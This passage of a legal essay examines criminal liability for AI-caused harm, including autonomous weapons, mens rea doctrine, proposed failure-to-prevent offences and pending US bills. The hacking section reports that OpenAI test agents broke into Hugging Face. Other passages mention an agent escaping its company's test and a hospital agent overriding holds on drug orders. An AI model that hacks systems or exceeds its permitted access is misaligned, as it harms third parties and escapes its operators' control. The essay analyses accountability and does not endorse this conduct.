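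*Bemba* also shows that a prosecutor who cannot prove intent can turn to command responsibility, a commander's liability for failing to control his troops, which requires much less knowledge. The judges did not find enough evidence of intent to try Bemba as a perpetrator, so they sent him to trial as a commander instead.

### The Yugoslavia tribunal's broader test

The UN set up a separate tribunal in 1993 to try crimes committed in the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Its statute had no equivalent of Article 30, so its judges worked out the mental element of each crime from customary law, treaties and national legal systems.

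*Stakić* (2003) concerned a politician who helped run the Bosnian municipality of Prijedor while Serb forces killed more than 1,500 people there. The trial chamber held that dolus eventualis was enough for murder as a war crime, and compared it with reckless murder in the United States.

*Galić* (2003) is closer to the problem of autonomous weapons because it concerned attacks on a city where fighters and civilians lived side by side. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb troops who shelled and sniped at Sarajevo for almost two years. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The judges relied on a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which "wilfully" includes recklessness. The commentary describes a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result,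 accepts the possibility of it happening".

The commentary uses the term "recklessness", but it defines dolus eventualis, because it requires acceptance. The definition excludes people who never had the consequences in mind. The *Galić* judges also held that an indiscriminate attack, which makes no distinction between fighters and civilians, can count as an attack on civilians. The tribunal's appeal judges confirmed that recklessness is enough in 2006, and again in 2008 in a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik.

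The tribunal closed in 2017, and the ICC does not have to follow these judgments. They still matter because national courts try many war crimes and need not follow Article 30. A German court, for instance, would generally apply the German rules on intent.

### Commanders, operators and programmers

In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has previously mistaken civilians for fighters. The general is under pressure to get results and dismisses the concerns. The weapon then misidentifies a school as an enemy compound and kills dozens of children and teachers.

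Coco thinks the general could be guilty of attacking civilians under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test. A conviction under Article 30 would be harder because the weapon's unpredictability makes it difficult to prove that the general was certain of the result. In a case based on recklessness, however, that unpredictability helps the prosecutor.

Some scholars would say that the general committed the crime "through another person", which the Rome Statute recognizes as a way of committing a crime even if that person is not criminally responsible. Coco replies that a weapon is not a person, and that the general committed the crime directly, as if by pulling a trigger. The choice makes little difference, since the general is a perpetrator either way.

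People who help the general are harder to hold liable. An accomplice must assist a crime, and there may be no crime if the weapon itself selected the school and the general lacked the required intent. A supplier who knew the weapon was unreliable could then escape liability because the general was merely reckless. At the ICC, an accomplice must also act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other international tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough. Coco sees a stronger case for liability when people work together. If a data analyst hides the weapon's false alarms, an engineer overrides its safeguards and the general authorises the strike, all three could be joint perpetrators, provided their plan was virtually certain to result in a crime.

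The Yugoslavia tribunal also convicted members of criminal groups for foreseeable crimes outside their common plan, and some writers want to extend this doctrine to autonomous weapons. Coco is not persuaded, because the doctrine still requires a person to have committed the unplanned crime. Many weapons programmes will also involve no criminal plan.

An operator's liability may depend mainly on what they do after the launch. Coco suggests that a user may be guilty by omission if they realise that a system is attacking unlawfully, have a duty to stop it and deliberately do nothing. The user must also have enough time and a working means to intervene, which a very fast weapon may not allow.

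Programmers are further from the battlefield and often finish their work long before an attack. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, argues that they can still control what a weapon does, because they help decide how it recognises targets and reacts to its surroundings. Bo would attribute harm to a programmer who could understand and foresee the risk and whose job included preventing it.

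Under this test, a programmer could be responsible if a badly designed algorithm mistakes farmers for fighters. Bo would generally not blame the programmer for enemy jamming, unforeseeable enemy tactics or another person's mistakes in labelling the training data. If the weapon is hacked, the programmer's responsibility depends on whether they could have foreseen the hack and protected the weapon against it. If a programmer adjusts the target settings during an operation, a court would have to consider what the programmer could foresee about that attack.

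Limiting responsibility to a programmer's own job is fair to individuals, but companies could benefit from dividing up the work so that nobody has to check for a known danger. Algorithms and data are also hard to separate in machine learning, because the training data largely determine what a system recognises. Bo accepts that programmers may eventually know enough about data failures to owe a duty of care, but assumes that they do not yet. A programmer who has seen test results showing which civilians a weapon misidentifies surely knows enough to owe that duty for that weapon.

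A programmer who caused civilian deaths is guilty of a war crime only if they also had the required state of mind. Few programmers want their weapons to kill civilians, so Bo warns that excluding recklessness and dolus eventualis would rule out responsibility in most of the likely cases. National courts can convict a programmer of negligent homicide for a death caused by a self-driving car, but negligence is not enough for these war crimes.

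### Weapons used to commit crimes on purpose

Greipl uses an example to test most writers' assumption that deliberate misuse is the easy case. A soldier wants to kill a particular wounded enemy who is out of the fight. Killing such a person is a war crime. The soldier activates a weapon trained on data, and the intended victim dies.

Most scholars would find the soldier guilty because a person who means to cause a death need not be sure of succeeding. But Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge", and a few scholars take this to mean that a person who wants a result must also know that it will occur. Under that reading, the soldier could escape liability by showing that the weapon was too unpredictable for anyone to be certain it would kill. A court would probably avoid this reading, because it would let a sniper who deliberately killed a prisoner with a difficult shot make the same argument.

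In Greipl's other, more troubling case, the weapon kills a different wounded soldier instead of the intended one. English and Italian law would transfer the intent to the actual victim, while German courts would generally treat the case as an attempted killing of the intended victim and a negligent killing of the other. Greipl thinks the German approach fits the Rome Statute better. Since the Statute does not punish negligence here, the soldier who used the weapon would be guilty of an attempt, but nobody would be guilty of the death.

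Greipl and Coco therefore disagree about how well the present law works. Coco considers it well suited to people who deliberately use AI systems as tools for international crimes. Greipl sees possible gaps even in those cases, and suggests that judges could close some of them by accepting dolus eventualis under Article 30. Coco instead suggests reconsidering the rules themselves, including by lowering mental thresholds where necessary. Coco's approach would be slower but is on firmer legal ground. Article 22 of the Statute, which Greipl relies on when discussing the wrong victim, requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. This makes it difficult to expand Article 30 by interpretation.

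### A system that misidentifies one civilian in a thousand

Suppose an army tests drones that attack anyone they identify as a fighter. In the tests, the drones wrongly identify 1 in 1,000 civilians as fighters and correctly identify 90% of fighters. A commander reads these results and considers using the drones in one district or across a whole city. The table assumes that errors are independent, that the test rates hold in the field, and that every attack kills one person.

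| | District | City |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians scanned | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Fighters scanned | 100 | 100 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 2 | 20 |
| Expected deaths of fighters | 90 | 90 |
| Civilians as a share of expected deaths | About 2% | About 18% |
| Chance of at least one civilian death | About 86% | Over 99.99% |

The drones have the same error rate in both places, but they do worse in the city because they scan ten times as many civilians to find the same number of fighters. A commander who remembers only the "one in a thousand" error rate could badly underestimate the danger.

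A soldier could check each target before the drones attack. This would prevent 90% of the mistaken attacks but delay the operation by a day. The commander decides not to wait and sends the drones into the district, where two civilians die.

Under the *Bemba* reading of Article 30, the commander probably escapes conviction, because an 86% chance of killing a civilian falls short of virtual certainty. If the commander had sent the same drones across the city, the chance of no civilian deaths would have been about two in a billion, and the prosecutor could have argued that the commander knew civilian deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events.

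That might still not be enough because, as Bo points out, the Rome Statute defines the crime by the conduct of directing an attack against civilians, not by the resulting deaths. The defence would argue that the commander directed every attack against fighters and that the system made mistakes. The prosecutor would reply that a person who is certain of those mistakes intends them in the legal sense. The requirement of strict interpretation favours the defence, though no international court seems to have decided the point.

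Another war crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian losses clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Twenty civilian deaths might not be clearly excessive if the attack also kills ninety fighters. Lawyers could also dispute whether people whom a weapon attacks by mistake count as incidental losses.

The Yugoslavia tribunal's reading helps the prosecutor much more. The commander had read the results, knew that civilians might die and went ahead. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and a check was available. If waiting the extra day would have done no harm, dropping the check is good evidence that the commander accepted the deaths. That inference would be much weaker if the commander expected an enemy attack that night.

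The defence has a serious argument in the district, where about 98% of the drones' targets would be fighters. Soldiers in urban combat often fire with less confidence than that. If infantry would have killed five civilians by mistake, the drones made the operation safer. That comparison justifies using the drones, but it does not explain why the commander dropped the check. A conviction under *Galić* is therefore possible in the district and much more likely in the city, where almost one target in five would be a civilian.

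Command responsibility looks like an easier route to liability. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them. Conscious disregard is close to the Model Penal Code's recklessness.

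However, these lower standards apply only if a subordinate committed a crime. Coco doubts that a weapon can be a subordinate or commit a crime. The people who launched the drones expected them to attack fighters, so they probably committed no crime either. The commander should have known that the drones would kill civilians, but Article 28 does not cover that failure by itself.

Suppose an operator sees on the video feed that a drone has selected a family collecting water. The operator has orders to stop mistaken attacks and can do so by pressing one button, but lets the attack continue. The operator knows that the victims are civilians, so a court could find the intent required for a war crime if it accepts liability by omission. A commander who should have known that operators were letting such attacks continue could then be liable under Article 28.

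Command responsibility therefore gives commanders a perverse incentive to remove human operators altogether, because it can make them liable for supervising operators badly but may not apply when there are no operators to supervise. A court applying *Galić* could treat the decision to remove operators as evidence of recklessness.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. At a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes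 the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a consensus rule.

Part of the dispute concerns individual responsibility. The chair of the expert group told Reuters (2026) in March that some states want new rules because they see accountability gaps in the existing law, which places duties on states and individuals, not machines. Russia and the United States consider the existing law sufficient.

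The group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would require states to "ensure individual accountability", partly by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version from June 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *Box V* (2026), welcomed the draft's recognition that responsibility cannot pass to machines. That principle would prevent a commander from blaming the weapon, but it does not establish who is guilty or what that person must have known.

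The December draft's wording on accountability leaves the mental element to criminal law, and a separate weapons treaty would not amend Article 30. The draft's practical recommendations could matter more in a trial. Under the draft, states should give personnel understandable controls, instructions and training on what the weapons can and cannot do. A commander who had completed that training could hardly deny knowing that the drones sometimes mistake civilians for fighters.

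## The case for new offences instead of proof of a guilty mind

War crimes law can leave a civilian's death unpunished because nobody involved had the mental state the offence requires. Some lawyers expect ordinary criminal law to fail in the same way when AI agents cause harm, and they would rather create new offences than broaden existing ones.

The argument for new offences starts with the number of people and companies that share the work of building and running an AI system. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, calls this the "problem of many hands", which makes it hard to identify the mistake that mattered. Awareness of the risk is also scattered among these people. An engineer may know how often an agent fails, a salesperson may know that hospitals use it for dangerous drugs, and the executive may know only that the launch is late, so perhaps none of them knows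 enough to be reckless.

The sceptics also doubt that people foresee enough to have a guilty mind. Sachoulidou cites the legal scholar Susanne Beck, who questions whether a general sense that a system might do damage can amount to intent. Even a negligence charge can fail if the system learns in ways that make the harm unforeseeable to everyone who built or ran it. In those cases Sachoulidou would accept a gap in responsibility rather than punish whichever human happens to be nearest.

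Courts could narrow the gap by treating knowledge that AI systems make mistakes as proof of intent. "Intentional" would then cover both a nurse who poisons a patient and a manager who buys imperfect software. Judges would have trouble confining the looser test to AI cases, and the public would learn less from a conviction about what the person had done.

### Ohm's testimony on hacking

Hacking is the sceptics' best example. In July 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents through a test of their hacking skills, and roughly 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed the incident before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his remark that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would "read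 like a criminal indictment".

But no employee did those things. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws and others. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the federal hacking law as it stands. Under the department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

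Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Johnson, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents a repetition is at least "knowing". But repetition seems to be better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, because a company that has read about the Hugging Face incident knows that its agents might attack somebody, but not that they are attacking a particular network at that moment. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, suggests that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards deliberately off could count as reckless disregard of a known risk. However, the statute still requires intentional access, and no court has ruled on how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

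Ohm's point, like Kiran Raj's objection to hacking charges, is weaker when somebody dies. In those cases, the sceptics have to rely on the arguments that awareness is scattered and foresight is poor.

Ohm mostly proposed civil remedies. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, lists a new right for victims of AI cyberattacks to sue developers and deployers, and strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Ohm also wanted lawmakers to consider strict liability for damage to critical infrastructure. Some writers want new crimes as well, because damages compensate victims but do not mark anyone as a criminal.

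### The responsible-officer rule

American courts already convict some executives without proof of a guilty mind. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were misbranded or adulterated. The jury acquitted the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody proved that he knew about the violations. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four. It held that the federal food and drug law put the burden of preventing such violations on people who stand "in responsible relation to a public danger".

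*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, told the company, and found evidence of them again a few months later. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and had not done so.

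Under the rule, the prosecutor must prove that a violation occurred, that the defendant's position carried authority over the matter, and that the defendant failed to prevent or correct the violation. An officer can argue in defence that he or she was powerless to do so, but must produce some evidence. The prosecutor must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

Courts have tolerated convictions without proof of a guilty mind because the penalties are usually small, but prison is still possible. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. The DeCosters had pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

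No general version of the rule covers AI. Congress would have to create an offence for the rule to attach to and decide which failures by an AI system count as violations.

### Punishing the creation of danger

The Model Penal Code's endangerment offence requires awareness of the risk, so it does not help a prosecutor who cannot prove awareness. Sachoulidou discusses a different kind of offence, which would punish releasing an AI system with unlimited capacity to learn and without sufficient safeguards. The prosecutor would have to prove the release, the nature of the system and the missing safeguards. The offence would not require an injury, so the court would not have to trace one back through the system's decisions.

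France has a narrower model. Article 223-1 of its penal code punishes a person who directly exposes someone else to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability by deliberately breaching a specific safety duty. The maximum is a year in prison and a fine of €15,000, or €75,000 for a company. The prosecutor has to identify a statute or regulation that imposes the duty, because a general duty to be careful is not enough. The prosecutor then has to prove that the breach was plainly deliberate and that it exposed someone to the risk.

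The French offence therefore still requires a guilty mind, but it concerns deliberately breaking a rule rather than being aware of the danger. A manager who deliberately skips a mandatory human check cannot escape liability by saying that the check seemed pointless. But if no regulator has yet required the check, skipping it is not an offence, however dangerous that is. This is a serious weakness when the technology changes faster than its regulations.

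England has long had an offence close to Sachoulidou's broader version. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as reasonably practicable, they do not expose the public to risks to health or safety. A breach is a crime even if no one is injured. The trustees of the Science Museum in London broke this law by poorly maintaining cooling towers that contained legionella bacteria. In 1993 the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger to people outside was enough, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

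Park's offence also required no injury, but it punished him because of his position. The English and French offences apply first to whoever created the danger, often the company. An English director is personally guilty only if they consented to the company's offence, connived in it, or contributed to it through neglect.

### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) borrows from a British law on corporate fraud. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the prosecutor must prove that a person associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

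That law depends on a human fraudster. An AI agent cannot commit fraud in the legal sense, so Slabe replaces the underlying crime with harm. The prosecutor would have to prove two elements:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Nobody has to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, so an agent that escapes from a company's own test would count.

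The company then has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. Slabe prefers it to Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, partly because prosecutors would not have to fit the system's behaviour to the elements of an existing crime.

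Reversing the burden of proof is practical because the company holds the test results, knows which safeguards it considered and can explain why it rejected them. An outsider might need months to reconstruct what a swarm of agents did, let alone work out who should have stopped it. A conviction could also allow a court to withdraw a model or put the company on probation while it builds a compliance programme, which an award of damages cannot do.

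Slabe presents *Dotterweich* and *Park* as American parallels to the offence, because they also separate the forbidden act from the defendant's fault. But the resemblance is limited, because Park could be convicted only if he had the power to prevent the violation, and the prosecutor had the ultimate burden of proving that he did. Slabe's defendant is a company, which has a broader defence but must prove it. Slabe also cites the American crime of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. That crime requires the failure to be wilful, so it is a precedent for punishing bad compliance, but not for doing so without proof of a guilty mind.

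### Hiding safety information

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 penalises a fault that is easier to prove than a guilty mind. A company that wants permission to put a self-driving car on the road has to give the government information about the car's safety. Section 24 makes it an offence to withhold safety information or to provide information that is false or misleading, subject to a defence of due diligence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Section 25 creates an aggravated offence, with a maximum of 14 years, if the car then kills or seriously injures someone in the kind of incident the information concerned.

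Suppose a company's tests show that its cars sometimes fail to detect cyclists at dusk, and it leaves the results out of its application. If a car later hits a cyclist at dusk, the prosecutor compares the results the company had with what it submitted. Nobody has to decide whether a director foresaw the collision, accepted it or trusted that it would not happen.

This offence fits the wrongdoing that people resent in a company much better than the responsible-officer rule, which applied to Park even though he had hidden nothing. It also does not apply to honest companies. But that limits its reach, because a company that reports a terrible failure rate and gets permission anyway has not committed the offence. It also needs a regulator that demands the information, and most AI agents have no equivalent of a vehicle licence.

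### The bills before American lawmakers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the federal hacking law to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. Roll Call reported that Hawley had described the plan as holding AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

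The details suggest a lower standard for developers. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. After the summer's incidents, any developer of a frontier model should know that its agents can hack, so most trials would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. The prosecutor would apparently still have to prove that they were not, so the bill's burden of proof is more favourable to defendants than that of Slabe's offence. But the bill is harsher in that executives could go to prison, as Murphy has said.

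The report describes liability for operators who know that their agent will "recklessly" cause damage. An agent cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so a court would probably have to apply the word to the operator. The obvious defendant would be someone who gives an agent broad access to a network after seeing it attack other computers.

The GUARD Act, a bill to protect children from chatbots, would create new offences but still require proof of a guilty mind. Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots* describes new crimes for companies that knowingly offer minors AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content. The bill as introduced in October 2025, U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), also covers "reckless disregard". It would impose fines of up to $100,000 for an offence, and would also punish companies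 that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that encourage suicide or violence. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company was aware of how its chatbot behaves, but not that it knew a particular child would die.

By contrast, SB 3444 in Illinois would shield developers of the most expensive models from liability for catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill creates no crime. If a court applied the shield in criminal cases, developers could still be convicted of reckless manslaughter, but not of negligent homicide or anything like Slabe's offence. A developer would then have good reason to keep its executives unaware of particular dangers.

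Other federal proposals are civil or regulatory. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers who fail to take reasonable care. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

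| Proposal | Civil or criminal | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Both | Lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Both | Recklessness about hacking damage |
| GUARD Act, harmful chatbots | Criminal | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
| AI LEAD Act, negligence claims | Civil | Failure to take reasonable care |
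| Illinois SB 3444 | Limits liability | Developers lose protection if intentional or reckless |
| Slabe's offence | Criminal | None for the prosecutor to prove; the company must prove reasonable precautions |

Without waiting for new laws, Florida's attorney general has widened an investigation of OpenAI to cover possible criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026) in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

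### Condemnation, burdens and useful work

A conviction for failing to prevent harm implies less blame than a conviction for manslaughter. That is fair if the company was merely careless, but much too lenient if an executive read a warning and ignored it. Even then, prosecutors with limited budgets may choose the failure-to-prevent charge because it is easier to prove.

British experience with bribery gives some reason to worry that a failure-to-prevent offence would punish companies while the individuals responsible go uncharged. In 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay about £497 million to settle charges in England that included failing to prevent bribery. Two years later prosecutors closed their investigation of individuals without charging anyone. They may have lacked the evidence, but shareholders paid for what somebody at the company had done. A failure-to-prevent offence would therefore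 be better as an addition to manslaughter than as a replacement for it.

The reversed burden is a harder problem. A company could be convicted even if the jury thought its precautions were as likely to be reasonable as not. This may be constitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state can make defendants prove a defence as long as prosecutors prove every element of the crime. Slabe's offence formally meets that test, but the Court also warned that there are limits to how far legislatures can redefine crimes this way. A defendant would argue that moving the entire question of fault into the defence exceeds those limits.

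English judges have accepted a reversed burden of proof in the Health and Safety at Work Act. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted it partly because the offence was regulatory, carried less moral blame than ordinary crimes and did not expose the defendant to prison. This reasoning supports a fine for an AI company. Slabe, however, wants a criminal conviction because it condemns, and making a defendant prove its innocence is harder to justify when the offence carries more disgrace.

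Sachoulidou also fears that an endangerment offence could stop developers from building systems that learn, even though learning usually improves such systems. "Sufficient safeguards" is a vague basis for imprisoning someone, and industry may end up writing the standards that define it. Most EU countries do not build AI systems, so their legislatures may lack the expertise to write such an offence well, and the EU's own powers over criminal law are limited. Sachoulidou still favours regulation, despite calling both new offences and the doctrine of permitted risk imperfect.

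Slabe rejects strict criminal liability for similar reasons: convicting careful companies along with careless ones would deter valuable work and weaken the message of a conviction. Critics of new liability laws would go further. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that even Hawley's civil bills would set American AI back, and at the September hearing several Republican senators worried about falling behind China. These objections concern how much to give up for safety, and they apply to any safety rule, criminal or not. They are weakest against an offence of hiding test results, since useful products are unlikely to depend on lying to a regulator.

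### The hospital company on trial

Suppose the company in the hospital example both built and deployed its agent, and a prosecutor charges it with Slabe's offence after the patient dies in month five.

The first element is the harm. The agent wrongly released the order, and a nurse failed to stop it. Slabe would require the prosecutor to prove only that the system caused or materially contributed to the harm, so the nurse's mistake would probably not protect the company. A single death would meet the statutory threshold if lawmakers chose "death or serious injury", but not if they copied the Illinois bill's figure of 100 people.

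The company also meets the second element because it developed and deployed the agent. If it had bought the agent from a software firm, each business could argue that it had done only one of those things. A statute would need to say "developed or deployed" and explain which precautions each business has to take.

The company's only remaining defence is to prove that going ahead without the sign-off was reasonable. It can point to its testing and to the nurses, but it had predicted in its own memo that the nurses would miss unsafe orders, and had described a safer alternative. The defence might succeed if the old way of releasing drugs was killing many more patients, but would almost certainly fail if the company went ahead only to beat a competitor to market.

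The table compares this result with the alternatives. The last column assumes the executive approved the release without reading the memo and had no other warning.

| Offence | On the original facts | If the executive never read the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter under the Model Penal Code | Executive may be guilty, if the risk was unjustified and the deviation gross | Not guilty |
| A responsible-officer offence covering AI agents | Executive guilty, having had the power to delay the release | Guilty |
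| French endangerment | Guilty only if a specific rule required the sign-off and the executive deliberately broke it | Same |
| Slabe's offence | Company guilty unless it proves reasonable precautions | Same |
| An offence like those in the Automated Vehicles Act | Guilty only if the company misled a regulator or withheld the test results | Same, unless the company proves due diligence |

Slabe's offence therefore removes the advantage of ignorance. If the company had never tested the agent, a manslaughter prosecution would be harder, but the company would have even less evidence to prove that it took care. The executive, however, faces no punishment under Slabe's offence, with or without the memo. A responsible-officer offence would make the executive liable, but it would treat someone who ignored a prediction of one death a year the same as someone who never saw it.

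Liability under Slabe's proposal also depends on luck. If the company got through its first year without a death, nobody could charge it with anything under the proposal, although it had exposed patients to the same danger. The English health and safety offence would not require a death.

Bad luck can hurt careful companies too. If ten companies all wait for the sign-off and have the same number of orders, each can still expect one death in ten years, so on average one patient a year will die across the ten. Slabe writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about", and a jury should acquit a company that had no reasonable way to reduce the risk further. But about once a year, one of the ten could have to prove in a criminal court that it had no such way.

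## When a known statistical risk is specific and unjustified enough

Even if a hospital company waits for the sign-off, it can expect its agent to kill one patient every ten years. Everyone who reads the memo knows this, but not which patient will die, in which hospital, or what will make the agent override that particular hold. Lawyers who favour prosecution see such a forecast as proof that the company was aware of the risk. Sceptics point out that railways, vaccine makers and road builders have similar forecasts, and that nobody thinks all of them should be imprisoned.

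### The builder who expects deaths

Suppose a builder employs 10,000 people for five years on a large site, and one worker in 10,000 dies each year despite good safety measures. The builder should expect five deaths, and the chance of none is below 1%. The Model Penal Code treats such near-certainty as knowledge, so, read literally, it would make the builder guilty of murder once the first worker died.

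Prosecutors don't charge builders with murder on that basis, and the American legal scholar Kenneth Simons tried to explain why in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A person has individualised knowledge if they know that an act will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small group at a definite time and place. A person has statistical knowledge if they know that a large or repeated activity will harm somebody sooner or later. Simons argues that acting with individualised knowledge is much harder to justify, and that many small risks, each acceptable in itself, do not add up to a knowing killing.

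Adding them up would produce strange results. Imagine a second builder with 20 workers, no harnesses and ten times the death rate. The chance that any of these workers dies over five years is only about 10%. If near-certainty of a death over a whole project counted as knowingly killing, the careful builder would be guilty of murder and the dangerous one would not, because the careful builder's site is bigger.

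Whether the victim can be identified in advance matters less. Someone who leaves a bomb on a crowded train has no idea who will die and still kills knowingly. Consent also doesn't fully explain the builder's case. Workers know that building sites are dangerous and accept wages for the work, but a falling crane can also kill a pedestrian who never accepted that risk. Similarly, hospital patients may never learn that an AI agent released their drugs.

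Simons's distinction between statistical and individualised knowledge matters more to the hospital executive the longer the agent runs, because the chance of a death rises from 63% over one year to 99.3% over five. Without the distinction, approving a five-year contract would be murder, while approving a one-year contract would be manslaughter at most. The executive would have individualised knowledge only if, say, an alert showed that the agent had just released a lethal order for a patient on ward 6 and the executive let it go through.

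The builder can still be guilty of lesser crimes. If the builder stops providing harnesses to save money and a worker falls to their death, the forecast of five deaths will help prosecutors prove manslaughter.

### One order or a whole year

The hospital memo describes one danger, but its size depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|
| One order | 0.02% |
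| One hospital for a year | 2.5% |
| All 40 hospitals for five months | 34% |
| All 40 hospitals for a year | 63% |
| All 40 hospitals for five years | 99.3% |

The defence would choose the first row, which measures risk per order. Manslaughter is the killing of a particular person, and the patient who died faced a risk of 1 in 5,000, which many people would accept for a drug they badly needed. Measuring risk per order also treats large and small companies alike. A company that sells the same agent to one hospital creates a 2.5% chance of a death in a year. It seems odd to call a rival reckless for having 40 customers when its patients are in no greater danger.

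The prosecutor would reply that the executive approved all the orders with one signature rather than one by one, and that the Code is concerned with the risk that the defendant's own conduct creates. Only someone at the top can see the total, so if the law counted each order separately, nobody would answer for a danger that appears only when the orders are added together.

Assessing the risk of each order separately also makes terrible acts look harmless. Suppose someone slips one poisoned tablet into a pharmacy's stock of 5,000. Each customer who takes a tablet runs the same risk as a patient in the hospital example, yet somebody is certain to die, and the poisoner is plainly a murderer.

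A tiny risk to each person is no defence for the poisoner, and the near-certainty that someone somewhere will die is not enough to make the careful builder guilty. The obvious difference is that the builder's site is useful, unlike the poisoned tablet. A court therefore has to consider what the risk was for, and cannot settle the matter by choosing a row in the table.

The choice of row matters less once the comparison includes benefits, provided that both sides use the same row. The sign-off would prevent 0.9 deaths a year, or 0.00018 deaths per order, and its cost per order is likewise far smaller than its cost per year. A defence lawyer who quotes the danger per order and the benefits per year is making a misleading comparison, as is a prosecutor who does the reverse.

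The unit still matters where the law sets a minimum level of risk. It could decide a Dutch case, because a single order does not create a considerable chance of death. It matters less in America, at least in Colorado after *Hall*, because a risk to life easily counts as "substantial" there.

### Something might go wrong

A forecast can also be too vague to count. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, distinguish three levels of foresight. A driver might foresee that a particular family will die, that the car could hit a pedestrian, or only that something might go wrong. They expect that many people who use AI will have foreseen only that something might go wrong, like a developer who releases a product despite suspecting that it still has unidentified faults.

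They also argue that accepting a known failure rate is not necessarily enough for mens rea, since every machine fails sometimes. That is surely right, and it protects both the careful builder and the company that waits for the sign-off.

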